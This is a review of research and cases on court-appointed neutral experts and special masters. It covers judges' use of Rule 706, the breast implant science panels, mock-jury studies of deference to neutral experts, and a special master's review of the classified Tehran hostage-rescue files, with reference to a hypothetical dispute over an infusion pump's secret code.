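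A more recent tally covers only economists. In *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, Sidak (2013) looked for federal cases in which a judge had publicly appointed a neutral economist and found five, excluding patent cases before Judge Richard Posner and one large antitrust settlement. The Federal Judicial Center lists three reports on appointed experts, the latest dated 2001. None of these sources gives a national count newer than the estimate of 225, which is almost four decades old.

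### Secret material and private conversations

The patent and trade secret cases in the 1993 study are the closest to the infusion pump dispute. Judges in these cases wanted basic help. One recalled being "in almost total ignorance" about computer software. Another told an expert to explain the language and the workings of the computer systems and not to decide the case. But one judge ordered an expert to answer "the question in the case", which was whether a device infringed a patent, and so gave the expert a role closer to deciding the case than interpreting the evidence.

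In one case, a court-appointed expert had to examine a list of a product's ingredients, which was the defendant's trade secret. The judge and the parties agreed that the defendant's agent would disclose the ingredients to the expert and that the two would discuss nothing else. This protected the secret and kept the agent from lobbying the expert in private. But the expert could not tell from this procedure alone whether the list was complete. A chemist might test the product against the list, but an engineer who receives part of a program may have no finished product to compare it with.

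In another case, one party claimed that a set of documents was privileged, meaning that the law allowed it to withhold them. The judge and the expert read the documents together, and the expert explained the business purpose and significance of each. The parties had jointly chosen the expert and did not oppose the arrangement. Cecil and Willging accept such private contact between judge and expert when the expert must learn a trade secret to advise on a protective order, and they compare it to a judge's in camera (private) review.

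The researchers were less happy with several other private contacts, which seemed more convenient than necessary. One judge let an expert question parties about entries in their account books, and another let an expert talk directly with the officers of an institution whose conditions were in dispute. The researchers thought the other side should at least have notice of such meetings and a chance to respond to what was said. This remedy only partly works for a real trade secret, because a party that has not seen the secret cannot easily answer technical claims about it.

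An appointment can also bring out evidence that one side has blocked. Opponents of a planned school for children with multiple handicaps claimed that the site lay on an earthquake fault. Strong experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused access for testing that might have settled the matter. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but he reopened it after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead. The expert helped mainly by knowing which tests to ask for, and the court had the power to make the defendants allow them.

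More than half of the judges who answered the question had spoken with their expert without the parties present. About half of those judges discussed only procedural matters, such as the expert's availability, while the rest also wanted technical advice. In one long trial, the expert sat with the judge throughout, and the two discussed the evidence during breaks and at the end of each day without ever telling the parties what they had said. The parties had agreed to this. Another judge made a record of every discussion and gave the parties its exact content. One judge who had avoided private talks regretted it because he had needed one-to-one teaching.

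Parties made only light use of their right under Rule 706 to test court-appointed experts. They formally deposed the expert in only about one case in four. Of 20 judges whose experts had testified, 15 said that a party had cross-examined the expert, and none suggested that the questioning had troubled the witness. Some of these experts may simply have been right, but any mistakes were less likely to be caught when parties did not question them.

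### How closely outcomes followed the expert

The researchers asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved "in a manner consistent with" the expert's advice or testimony. They received 58 answers:

- In 51 cases, including all seven jury trials, the outcome matched the expert's advice.
- In three, the judge combined the expert's information with other information to shape a solution.
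- In two, the expert had only explained the technical issues and had given no advice to follow.
- In two, the outcome did not match. Both were bench trials that the judge decided on legal grounds separate from the technical question.

That is agreement in 88 percent of the cases. The researchers concluded that the old worry about an undeserved "aura of infallibility" seemed justified.

The figure is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears. In 21 of the 51 matching cases, the judge volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the most important one. Seven of these cases had settled, and the judge merely believed that the settlement fitted the expert's report. In three others, the judge had doubted one party's expert, and the appointed expert removed or eased the doubt by agreeing with that expert. The study also did not compare these cases with similar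 ones in which the judge appointed nobody, so it cannot show how many would have ended the same way without the appointed expert.

The rate at which judges agree with appointed experts does not measure the experts' accuracy. If a judge adopts the expert's answer in all 100 disputes, agreement will be 100 percent whether the expert was right 95 times or 55 times. Telling these cases apart requires checking the expert's answers against independently known right ones, and the study did not include such a check.

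Judges appoint experts when the ordinary process has failed, which also raises the rate of agreement. Of 36 judges who had made a single appointment and described their concerns, 18 said that one or both parties had not offered believable expert testimony. In other cases, well-qualified experts had disagreed and neither was more persuasive. An appointed expert will usually settle the matter in either situation, because the judge has little to weigh against the expert's view. The 88 percent figure therefore should not be applied to disputes in which both parties have strong evidence and the judge can follow it. It may be a fairer guide to disputes over secret material that only one side can read.

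The researchers heard only from judges, not from the losing parties. The judges were recalling cases they had run and experts they had mostly picked themselves. All but two of 65 said they were satisfied with the expert's services, and one described the expert as "probably the most wonderful man I ever met". A judge who had never appointed an expert suspected that persuading someone to serve might leave a judge "committed to the expert's view". The researchers could not test this but thought it plausible.

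The evidence about juries is even thinner, because a judge can only guess what moved the jurors. The researchers collected 12 jury cases, including some added from judges who had used the rule repeatedly, and the appointed expert appeared to dominate in nine. In the most striking case, many workers claimed damages over their working conditions. A court-appointed doctor examined every one of them, and the jury followed the doctor's finding each time, sometimes for the worker and sometimes for the company. In 13 of 16 asbestos cases before another judge, juries agreed with the court's expert about whether disease was present. Juries usually knew that the court had appointed the expert. The researchers were wary of their result because psychologists had not been able to produce the same deference in the laboratory.

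Some judges would welcome some deference from jurors to neutral experts. Sidak quotes Posner's opinion in a 2002 price-fixing appeal, which urged the trial judge to appoint an economist. Posner wrote that jurors might not understand the neutral expert perfectly, but they would know that the expert had "no axe to grind," and they could, to a degree, take the testimony on faith. Later, while sitting as a trial judge, Posner nominated Sidak as a neutral expert on damages in two patent disputes, one between Apple and Motorola and one brought by Brandeis University. Sidak served in the second.

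Sidak concluded that courts should make many more such appointments. He argues that a neutral economist can help the judge decide which testimony to admit, help jurors understand conflicting experts, and bring about earlier settlements. The range of estimates in some cases supports him. When Oracle sued Google over software for mobile devices, the parties' damages figures ran from zero to $6.1 billion, and the judge appointed his own economist. But Sidak runs an economics consulting firm, so he has an interest in the question, and his claim that the benefits "would surely exceed the costs" rests on argument and experience rather than a comparison of outcomes. The cases he describes are also easier than the pump case in one respect, because each side in a damages dispute usually has an economist who can challenge the neutral estimate, so the jury doesn't have to take much on faith.

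His article also cites *Gorton v. Todd* (2011), in which a federal court in California listed considerations for using Rule 706. One was whether a party's circumstances limit the adversarial process's ability to produce accurate findings. This could favor appointments in secrecy cases, because a party that is not allowed to read the central evidence seems to fit that description well, though the court was not writing about secrets.

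### Two panels of scientists in the breast implant cases

In the 1990s thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming that the silicone caused connective tissue diseases such as lupus. Two federal judges each appointed a panel of neutral scientists to examine the claim. Hooper, Cecil and Willging studied both panels in *Neutral Science Panels* (2001). Judge Robert Jones, in Oregon, had about 70 cases and needed to decide whether the plaintiffs' scientific testimony was reliable enough to admit. Judge Sam Pointer, in Alabama, was managing the early stages of some 27,000 cases from across the country and wanted testimony that courts everywhere could use.

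| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the scientists | Technical advisers | Court-appointed experts under Rule 706 |
| Product | Separate reports to the judge | A joint report and videotaped testimony |
| Questioning by the parties | One hearing, limited to the scientific basis of the reports | Depositions, then cross-examination on video |
| Time from selection to completion | About four months | Three years |
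| Cost | About $76,000 | About $1 million, plus over $1 million for the scientists' lawyers |
| Who paid | The parties | Mainly the courts for the panel; the parties for the lawyers |

The Oregon judge asked his first cousin, a retired professor of biochemistry, to find the scientists, and the lawyers did not object. Neutral scientists were hard to find because many of the candidates in immunology and toxicology had research or consulting ties to the manufacturers, and most of the state's rheumatologists had endorsed a newspaper article that denied any link between implants and disease. The judge found a rheumatologist in Seattle and replaced the toxicologist with a biochemist.

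Six people spent six months telephoning hundreds of scientists to recruit the national panel. They excluded anyone who had done research on implants or taken a public position on them, which protected neutrality but ruled out many of the people who knew the subject best. They also required each candidate to sign a form certifying that they had no conflicts of interest. This revealed conflicts that had not come up in conversation. One candidate said on the telephone that they had no conflict, then declined to sign after admitting to paid testimony for a manufacturer six months earlier. Every scientist who eventually joined had refused at least once. The recruiters told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year.

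The parties sent the national panel more than 35 feet of documents, and the judge had to make the parties pick out the most important articles. Each panel member also searched the published literature independently and rarely found anything the parties had not supplied, which made the members confident that they had seen the relevant evidence. A reviewer of secret code cannot run the same check because there is no public literature on the code to search.

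In November 1998 the four members reported that they had found no scientific basis for the claim that implants cause the diseases in question. Hooper and colleagues note that the conclusions of both panels were consistent with those of independent scientific panels that later looked at related issues. The 1993 study lacked this kind of outside check, which is the best evidence in either study that court-appointed scientists can get a hard question right. The check was possible because the science was public and other scientists could work through it again.

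The panels' influence was less automatic than the earlier 88 percent figure might suggest. In Oregon the court's epidemiologist, a specialist in patterns of disease, generally thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had used accepted methods. But the judge excluded their testimony on other grounds, along with the rest of the plaintiffs' scientific evidence of a link to disease. The judge could compare each opinion with four separate reports and a hearing on them.

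Some of the disagreement about the national report was over which question the scientists had answered. Judge Pointer had told them to use the standard of proof customary in their fields. A plaintiffs' lawyer objected that scientists demand more certainty than a civil court, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A panel can be right that science has not established a link without resolving what a jury has to decide. Pointer reduced this problem by also asking the members whether other qualified scientists could reasonably disagree with them.

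The panel's findings were supposed to reach juries on videotape. Each scientist explained the work on camera, and lawyers for both sides cross-examined over eight days in April 1999. The recording would go with each case back to its home court, where the trial judge would rule on most of the objections. By March 2001 the tapes were still being edited and no jury could see them yet. Early signs were that the written report had encouraged many of the remaining cases to settle, so the panel seems to have influenced lawyers first.

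Cross-examination burdened the scientists in ways they had not foreseen. Some were surprised that they had to give depositions, although the judge's original order had said so. The plaintiffs asked for the scientists' notes and messages to one another, and Judge Pointer ruled that such material was generally open to inspection. The scientists' lawyer warned that this would probably be "the last time we ever see scientists as panelists". One panel member, who had asked two university colleagues for help through the approved procedure, was surprised to learn that their names went to the parties' lawyers. After that she was reluctant to consult anyone. Independent reviewers often need to consult colleagues, and a confidentiality order over secret material would restrict them further.

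The depositions, however, brought out a conflict-of-interest complaint that the screening had not prevented. While serving on the panel, one member had asked a manufacturer for money to support a professional conference on an unrelated subject. The Los Angeles Times, in *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*, identified him as Peter Tugwell, a rheumatologist at the University of Ottawa, and the company as Bristol-Myers Squibb. The company replied that the dealings were minimal and proper and concerned arthritis treatments. The plaintiffs asked the judge to disqualify Tugwell and withdraw the whole report.

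Judge Pointer refused, finding the work objective and unbiased. He thought the failure to disclose was understandable because the instructions were ambiguous. The form had told members to report any change in their circumstances to the selection panel, which by then no longer existed. But the judge let the plaintiffs' lawyers cross-examine Tugwell about the contacts at length, so that future jurors could judge them too. He later thought he should have put the rules on conflicts in writing and repeated them. He also said that under a stricter definition of a conflict, at least one of the four scientists would have declined to serve.

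## Experiments on how jurors and citizen panels use neutral experts

The judges in the 1993 federal study could only guess why a jury had agreed with the court's expert. Researchers can test possible explanations by staging the same trial for several groups of people and changing one feature, such as who appointed the expert. These mock-jury experiments measure three effects that are easy to confuse but can each occur alone: jurors may understand the evidence better, defer more to the expert, or reach verdicts that follow the strength of the evidence more closely.

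### Deference to the court's expert

In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a videotaped reenactment of a rape trial. The expert testified about either rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of psychological reactions reported among rape victims, or a lie detector test. Some viewers saw an adversarial expert and others a nonadversarial one, as when a court appoints the expert. The testimony was either one-sided or balanced, and a control group heard no expert. Then 540 viewers deliberated in juries, while 146 alternates judged the case without discussing it.

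Jurors gave the nonadversarial expert no more weight than the adversarial one, which goes against the fear that a court's expert overwhelms a jury. They also thought no worse of the judge or of the trial's fairness. But the jurors who deliberated responded less to the content of the testimony when the expert was nonadversarial. That could matter a great deal with secret evidence, because an engineer who has read the infusion pump's code might qualify a report carefully, and jurors who pay less attention to content might treat it much like an unqualified one.

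Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found that mock jurors tended to defer to the court's expert. The jurors heard a civil case about an injury in a car accident. Each side had its own medical expert, and in some versions a court-appointed expert also testified, siding with either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, but the defendant was sometimes a corporation. Jurors sided with the court's expert except when that expert favored a corporate defendant. Cooper and Hall discuss the result in terms of heuristic processing, or relying on shortcuts, such as a speaker's status, instead of working through the arguments.

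Another possible explanation is that jurors followed the majority rather than the court's choice, since the court's expert always broke a tie between the parties' experts. The exception also matters for the pump case, in which a patient is suing a company, because a court-appointed engineer who found the code sound would be in the one position where these jurors did not follow the neutral expert.

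*Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking* (Penrod and Cutler, 1989) describes an experiment that gives the clearest sign that court-appointed experts have an undeserved aura. In it, 290 students watched a videotaped robbery trial that depended on one eyewitness. In some versions, the witness had identified the defendant under good conditions. The robber wore no disguise and hid the weapon, and the police held a fair lineup two days later. In other versions, the robber was disguised and showed the weapon, and the police held the lineup two weeks later and gave suggestive instructions. A psychologist hired by the defense or appointed by the court explained how such conditions affect memory. The testimony was identical, but the court-appointed psychologist answered questions only from the judge.

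Of the students who heard no expert, 57 percent voted to convict, compared with 30 percent of those who heard the court's expert. The same testimony from the defense's expert had only a trivial effect on how much students believed the eyewitness overall. The court's expert made students more doubtful of the eyewitness whether viewing conditions were good or bad, but did not make them significantly better at distinguishing between the two.

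Students distinguished the conditions significantly better only when the prosecution called an opposing expert, and 42 percent convicted in that case. An average of about 48 students received each form of expert advice, so the gap between 30 and 42 percent could easily be chance, but the gap between 30 and 57 percent probably is not. Penrod and Cutler suggest that students weighed the defense's expert together with the other witnesses but considered the court's expert separately because only the judge had questioned that expert.

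This makes the experiment an imperfect test of Rule 706, which lets every party cross-examine the court's expert. It is closer to a case about secret code, in which the patient's lawyer is allowed to ask questions but doesn't know enough to ask good ones.

In a more recent experiment, *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018) gave an insanity case to 150 people called for jury service. They compared the parties' experts with court-appointed ones, and ordinary testimony with concurrent testimony, or "hot-tubbing", in which opposing experts testify together and talk directly to each other. Neither the experts' affiliation nor the format changed the verdicts. Concurrent testimony made the experts who favored the defense seem more credible, but it didn't improve jurors' understanding of what they heard. Jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defense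 mattered more than either reform. With only 150 participants, however, the study could have missed a modest effect.

Two of these four experiments found that jurors followed a court's expert, and two found that the expert had no extra influence on their decisions. Jurors seem to defer less when they start with strong views about the subject, such as insanity pleas or corporations. In the federal study, juries agreed with the court's expert in all seven real jury trials, but judges in that study had often appointed an expert because the parties' own experts were unconvincing. Jurors are likely to have fewer opinions about source code than about insanity, which removes one of the limits on deference.

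### Blinded experts and the value of a label

Robertson and Yokum tested the proposal to hide from experts which side is paying them. A national sample of 275 mock jurors watched an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. The researchers randomly presented one of the experts, or neither, as blinded and varied whether the judge explained blinding to the jurors.

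Jurors found the blinded expert significantly more credible. With neither expert blinded, 46 percent found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert for the patient doubled the odds of a verdict in the patient's favor, which would raise that share to about 63 percent. A blinded expert for the doctor halved the odds, which would lower it to about 30 percent. Simulated damages rose or fell by more than $100,000. Robertson and Yokum think that jurors had been awarding less when they were unsure, and that a blinded expert made them surer. They conclude that a litigant may gain from using a blinded expert even if the judge gives no special instruction.

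The result is strong evidence that blinded experts persuade jurors, whichever side they testify for. The researchers had written negligent care into the case, so a finding of negligence was arguably correct. A blinded expert for the doctor moved jurors away from that finding about as much as one for the patient moved them toward it. Whether blinding improves verdicts therefore depends on whether it makes experts more accurate.

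The same article cites a study of asbestos claims in which a panel of "independent" radiologists had in fact been retained by defense lawyers. The panel found abnormalities 4.5 percent of the time, while radiologists hired by plaintiffs' lawyers had found them 95.9 percent of the time. If jurors give weight to the word "independent", a court needs to control who may use it.

The follow-up studies in *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended the test to group deliberation and criminal trials. Juries in a civil case again saw blinded experts as more credible, though they also discussed other facts and their competing values at length. In a criminal case, a blinded defense expert made acquittal more likely, but a blinded prosecution expert did not have a similar effect on convictions. Jurors thus seem less influenced by a neutral label when it favors a conclusion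 they are reluctant to reach.

### Understanding the evidence and using it

In an earlier experiment with 538 participants and the same robbery trial, Penrod and Cutler found that jurors can understand a fact and still fail to use it. In that experiment, the defense had hired the only expert. Penrod and Cutler measured effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages on a standard scale, and treated a *d* of 0.3 as noteworthy.

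Participants knew that a disguise makes an identification less reliable. But without an expert, they found the eyewitness almost equally credible under good and bad viewing conditions (*d* = −0.01). With an expert, viewing conditions had a noticeable effect on credibility (*d* = 0.34). Much of the expert's benefit came from getting participants to apply what they already knew.

The form of the testimony mattered too. When the expert only described how memory works, viewing conditions had a large effect on verdicts (*d* = 0.94, compared with 0.20 with no expert). When the expert added percentages from experiments, viewing conditions had almost no effect (*d* = 0.08). This is a reason for caution about filling a report on secret code with error rates. But the description without percentages also made participants more willing to convict when the eyewitness was less confident. Penrod and Cutler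 could not explain this and took it as some evidence of confusion.

Other research has tried to improve jurors' understanding directly. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews a study by Hans and colleagues in which mock jurors watched a one-hour trial with conflicting experts on mitochondrial DNA from hairs. Jurors did better if they had a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking questions did not help in such a short trial, though other studies have found that they help. The researchers tested jurors before and after deliberation, and those with less formal education, who had understood less at first, gained the most from deliberating. A court could supply a glossary and a checklist in a secrecy case without much risk, but the owner of the secret might object to the slides.

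A neutral source can also teach jurors before the parties' experts appear. The Federal Judicial Center made a video to introduce jurors to the patent system, and a small study found that it greatly increased their knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video took the patent office's view of disputes and might bias jurors. A test of knowledge cannot settle this objection, because a video can both inform jurors and bias them.

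The evidence on whether opposing experts improve decisions is mixed. Hans describes an experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera in which community members read a case summary with either strong or weak scientific testimony from a defense expert. Hearing an opposing expert made them more skeptical of the defense expert, even when the testimony was strong. They could tell strong research from weak, but the opposing expert did not make them better at it. In the eyewitness experiment, by contrast, a second expert helped.

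A smaller study found some benefit from discussion. Salerno and McCauley (2009), in *Mock Jurors' Judgments About Opposing Scientific Experts*, gave 55 students a civil trial with one high-quality and one low-quality expert. After deliberating, the students' ratings of the defendant's culpability moved toward the better expert's position. The shift was larger among students who tended to enjoy effortful thinking less.

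Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the opposing expert can say. Hans reports that Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett tested several replies to a prosecution fingerprint expert. A defense expert who said that the print was too poor to judge, or that it excluded the defendant, neutralized the prosecution's evidence. A defense expert who discussed methods and the substantial error rates in fingerprint work was less effective. In another study, however, general testimony about the limits of firearms examination did weaken the prosecution's case. An engineer barred from reading the pump's code can offer only general criticism, such as how often code reviewers miss faults, while the neutral expert can discuss the program itself.

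Real trials also show what can go wrong when an expert's testimony gets no specific reply. Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, assessed jury verdicts in 13 complex trials and judged 11 of them at least moderately defensible. In an asbestos trial with several plaintiffs, the plaintiffs' expert testified that asbestosis gets worse over time. The defense called no one to explain that it progresses differently in different people, so the jurors followed the testimony they had heard and awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would become as sick as the worst-affected one.

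### Experts in citizen panels

Citizen panels have no opposing lawyers, so the organizers usually choose the witnesses, often with an advisory group that includes people from different sides of the issue. Panel members put their own questions to the witnesses. Most studies of these panels measure members' knowledge and opinions before and after the event. This can show that members changed, but not how much of the change came from the experts.

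One well-studied format is the deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of people completes a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups, questions experts and politicians with competing views, and then completes the questionnaire again. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell 2002) describes a 1994 poll about crime, in which about 300 people took part over a weekend in Manchester, England. At the end, they answered more factual questions correctly and many of their opinions had changed. For example, fewer of them supported sending more offenders to prison.

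In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied when members of a citizens' jury changed their attitudes. They surveyed jurors considering the future of a road through rainforest in Queensland, Australia, at the start, after the information stage and at the end. Most of the change came during the information stage, before the formal discussion. With a dozen jurors and no control group, the study is suggestive at best. If the pattern is general, however, the person who selects the briefing has more influence over a panel than the person who runs its discussions.

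*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two English citizens' juries with 36 members in total. After hearing from expert witnesses, the members weighed an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. They put accuracy first in two medical scenarios, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. They didn't need access to any company's secrets, because they were asked what they valued in hypothetical systems. A panel deciding whether a particular system was safe to release would depend much more on its experts' factual reports.

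### When only the experts can see the answer

None of these mock-jury experiments varied whether the other side's expert could read the evidence, and none told jurors that a neutral expert was the only outsider who had read it. *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* studied the effects of keeping information from jurors, but focused mainly on how they respond to the expected consequences of their verdict. The closest design is a laboratory game in which experts know the right answer and everyone else has to decide whether to believe them.

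Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, gave participants math problems with two possible answers and 60 seconds for each problem. A correct answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing. Before each problem, the researchers picked two participants as experts and showed them the correct answer. Each expert then told the other participants "a" or "b", and could lie. One expert earned money when the other participants answered correctly, and the second expert earned money when they answered wrongly. Everyone knew this, but not which expert was which.

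The researchers then changed the rules. In some rounds, experts paid a penalty for lying. In others, the experimenter checked their statements, either every time or half the time, and replaced any false statement with the truth before reading it out. In a third variation, the experts exchanged reasons for their answers, and participants read the transcript. The researchers divided participants at the group's median score on a standard math test, and called a problem hard if fewer than half of the people working alone solved it.

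The table gives the estimated average earnings per problem. The estimates come from a statistical model, which is why one slightly exceeds the possible maximum of 50 cents.

| What participants received | Lower math scores | Higher math scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert statements | $0.09 | $0.16 | $0.29 | $0.02 |
| Statements from two opposed experts | $0.07 | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.13 |
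| The same, with an exchange of reasons | $0.27 | $0.34 | $0.45 | $0.12 |
| The same, with a $1 penalty for lying | $0.28 | $0.32 | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| The same, with a $15 penalty for lying | $0.35 | $0.36 | $0.53 | $0.40 |
| The same, with every statement checked | $0.26 | $0.32 | $0.45 | $0.38 |

Competing statements alone did not help the weaker participants, who earned 7 cents with them and 9 cents without. If they left no blanks, earning 7 cents means they were right about 57 percent of the time. A $15 penalty raised their accuracy to about 85 percent and closed the gap with the stronger participants. Even a $1 penalty closed most of the gap, although an expert could gain up to $5.50 by deceiving everyone. Boudreau and McCubbins had not expected such a small penalty to work so well.

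The results for hard problems are the most relevant to secret technical evidence, because participants could do little to check those problems themselves. Letting the experts argue helped on easy problems but not on hard ones, where participants earned 12 cents when the experts exchanged reasons and 13 cents when they didn't. The researchers suspect that the arguments were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying. Penalties and full checking raised earnings on hard problems to between 34 and 53 cents.

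Checking only half the time gave erratic results on hard problems. On average, participants lost 9 cents with this rule alone, earned 43 cents when a $1 penalty was added, and earned 14 cents when the penalty was $2. Nothing in the rules accounts for the worse result with the larger penalty, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

A court could imitate the checking by having a second engineer with full access to the pump's code verify a random share of the first engineer's statements. Jurors would know about the checks but never see the code. But the experimenter in the game always knew the right answer, whereas a second engineer can make the same mistake as the first. Penalties for lying also don't prevent honest errors, which are the main worry with a neutral expert. And neither expert in the game was neutral, since one always profited when participants got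 the answer wrong.

In a direct test, researchers would stage the pump trial, sometimes planting a fault in the code. Some jurors would hear only a neutral engineer, and others would also hear an engineer for the patient, who would have access to the code in some trials but not in others. Because the researchers would know which programs were faulty, they could measure whether jurors trusted the neutral engineer more when the engineer was right than when wrong.

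## Cases in which the intermediary handled classified files

Judges, unlike jurors, can read classified files themselves, but they may lack the time to read thousands of pages or the background to see which details are sensitive. The opposing party can seldom help because its lawyers rarely see the files. Most judges therefore rely on the agency's explanation. A few have sought an outside reader, and the task they had in mind has mattered more than the reader's qualifications.

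### The hostage rescue files

In April 1980, the US military tried and failed to rescue Americans held hostage at the embassy in Tehran. The next year the *Washington Post*, on behalf of its reporter R. Scott Armstrong, asked the Department of Defense for records of the mission under the Freedom of Information Act. The act requires federal agencies to release records unless an exemption covers them. One exemption protects records that an agency has properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy.

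The newspaper sued in 1984. The first phase of the case concerned four official reviews of the mission, and the second concerned the working files. Oberdorfer (1991), in *Washington Post v. United States Department of Defense*, put these files at about 2,000 documents and more than 14,000 pages, including handwritten notes, intelligence messages and military plans. The department filed twelve volumes to justify withholding all or part of them. The *Post* decided that answering would cost too much, and Judge Louis Oberdorfer let Armstrong continue the case.

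Armstrong could not see the files, so he could not tell which claims of secrecy were weak. Oberdorfer could see them but had no practical way to read them all. His law clerks had recently spent several months on a similar but less sensitive case, and they would have needed security clearances before starting this one. In June 1987, Oberdorfer suggested appointing a special master. Armstrong supported the idea, but the department objected and offered to prepare a random sample, perhaps every fiftieth or hundredth page, which would have given the judge 280 or 140 pages to read.

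Oberdorfer thought a random sample unsuitable for this case but did not explain why in any detail. Wald (1988), in *In Re United States Department of Defense*, the appeals court's opinion on the appointment, gave fuller reasons. A random sample can miss unusual documents, or accidentally protect unremarkable ones that the public should see. The hostage files illustrate the risk. About fifteen of the documents raised a separate question, which was whether they belonged to Congress and so fell outside the act. If someone had drawn 28 documents at random from the 2,000, the chance of getting none of those fifteen would have been about 81 percent:

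(1 − 28/2,000)^15 ≈ 0.81

A representative sample reduces this risk, because the person choosing it reads everything first and picks documents that each represent a larger group. But choosing them takes judgment, and Oberdorfer did not want the department to make the choice. Another federal appeals court had warned in 1981 of an "obvious danger" that the government would choose the documents for which its claims looked strongest.

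In January 1988, Oberdorfer appointed Kenneth Bass, a Washington lawyer who had held a top-secret clearance as the Justice Department's counsel for intelligence policy. Bass was to examine the files in camera, select a representative sample, and summarize the arguments that each side had made "or could make" about them. The summary was especially useful to Armstrong, who could not frame arguments about pages he had never seen. Oberdorfer told the parties that Bass would make no recommendation and that they could challenge his conclusions in court.

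### The appeal over the appointment

The department asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to cancel the appointment through a writ of mandamus, an order that appeals courts reserve for extraordinary errors by a trial judge. The department did not question Bass's qualifications or integrity. The court refused by two votes to one.

Wald concluded that several facts together met the "exceptional condition" test then in Rule 53. The files were huge, getting security clearances for the clerks would take months, and Oberdorfer had neither an impartial expert nor an informed opponent to help him test the department's claims. She distinguished the case from *La Buy*, in which the trial judge had handed whole trials to a master, because Bass would not decide anything.

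Wald called the case one of a kind and limited the ruling accordingly. Under it, a judge may appoint a master to organize the review of classified documents if there are too many for the judge and a law clerk to examine, the judge has reasonably found serious problems with the alternatives, and the judge keeps the power to decide.

Judge Kenneth Starr dissented. He argued that a judge could appoint a master under the rule only if some condition "requires" one, and that a judge who had not tried the usual methods could hardly say they had failed. Random sampling was available, and Starr suspected that Oberdorfer had not even read the department's classified index of the documents. The majority replied that nothing in the record supported this suspicion. Starr also asked what made this case different from any other large case about national security files. Armstrong's lawyer had indicated at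 the hearing that Oberdorfer did not trust the government to draw even a random sample. Starr thought that if this was the reason, the judge should say so.

He also quoted an earlier warning from his own court that a master in such a case exercises a judge's power if the judge does not check the master's important decisions, and saves little time if the judge checks them all. This is a serious objection to a master who rules on individual documents, but it mostly did not apply to Bass, because Oberdorfer would rule on the sample himself. Choosing the sample was still a decision, though, and Oberdorfer could not fully check it without reading the other documents. He could only examine Bass's method and listen to the parties' objections.

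### What Bass found and what the judge did with it

Bass reported in December 1989, almost two years after his appointment. He had read all the files and consulted both sides about the legal issues. He submitted an explanation of his method, descriptions of 28 sample documents, and a nineteen-page summary of the arguments. He sorted the disputes over national security into five categories:

- documents that the department had apparently classified some time after writing them, perhaps after receiving the *Post*'s request;
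- classified information that unofficial sources had published, such as a memoir by Colonel Beckwith, who led the ground force;
- information that, according to Armstrong, the government had since released elsewhere, for instance in budget documents;
- "open secrets" that, according to Armstrong, anyone could work out from official releases and common sense;
- information that the government had released by mistake.

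Bass warned that the sample represented the legal issues in the files but not how often each one arose. Even if the department had wrongly withheld 7 of the 28 sampled documents, that would not show that it had wrongly withheld a quarter of the 2,000. A random sample would have allowed a rough estimate, but Oberdorfer gave that up to see each type of dispute.

In the first category, Bass worked out from the markings on many documents that the department had classified them in 1982 or later, after the *Post* had asked for them. The president's rules allowed this only if a senior official personally reviewed each document. Bass noticed that Major General Rice, who had supervised the department's review, had not claimed in his sworn statement to have done so. The department then filed fuller statements, according to which Rice had examined every document and often overruled his staff. Oberdorfer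 accepted them, and the gap Bass had found did not lead to the release of any documents. The department also admitted that many documents lacked required markings and undertook to correct all 2,000.

Armstrong could contribute more to the disputes about published information. He filed four volumes of public material that he expected to match the files. The department argued that it could ignore such material unless it was an official government release and identical to the withheld text. Oberdorfer disagreed. Only the department could compare the two texts, so a requester who had to prove an exact match would almost always lose.

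Bass's descriptions and Armstrong's material together showed that the department had withheld code names that former senior officials had already published in books. It had also blacked out the names of agencies whose part in the mission the government had acknowledged. In an intelligence report, it had protected a source whom a reader could identify from the report's date and a published book. The judge ordered further explanations for passages in four of the documents but did not order their release.

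The department won in most respects. Congress had told courts to give "substantial weight" to an agency's view of the danger, and Oberdorfer found most of the secrecy justified. He also ruled that the congressional transcript in the sample, which represented the fifteen or so disputed documents, still belonged to Congress. He rejected Armstrong's charge of bad faith and his request that Bass or the court supervise the department's next review. But the department did not win the case outright, because its written justifications were not detailed enough. It had described one document of more than 250 pages in about seven pages.

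The department had hoped that Judge Oberdorfer's rulings on the sample would guide its review of the other documents. But he had to avoid revealing what the four documents contained, and he admitted that his discussion of them was "necessarily vague and possibly cryptic". Even when a reader like Bass can show a judge where the problem lies, secrecy may prevent the judge from explaining it to the public.

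### The results and the bill

While re-examining the sample, the department released the only document in the "released by mistake" category, the transcript of a general's background briefing for reporters. According to Oberdorfer (1992), in *Washington Post v. United States Department of Defense*, the department had produced "several key documents" by April 1992 and was reviewing the 2,000 it still withheld. This was eleven years after the original request, and Bass's work, including the appeal over his appointment, had taken about two of those years.

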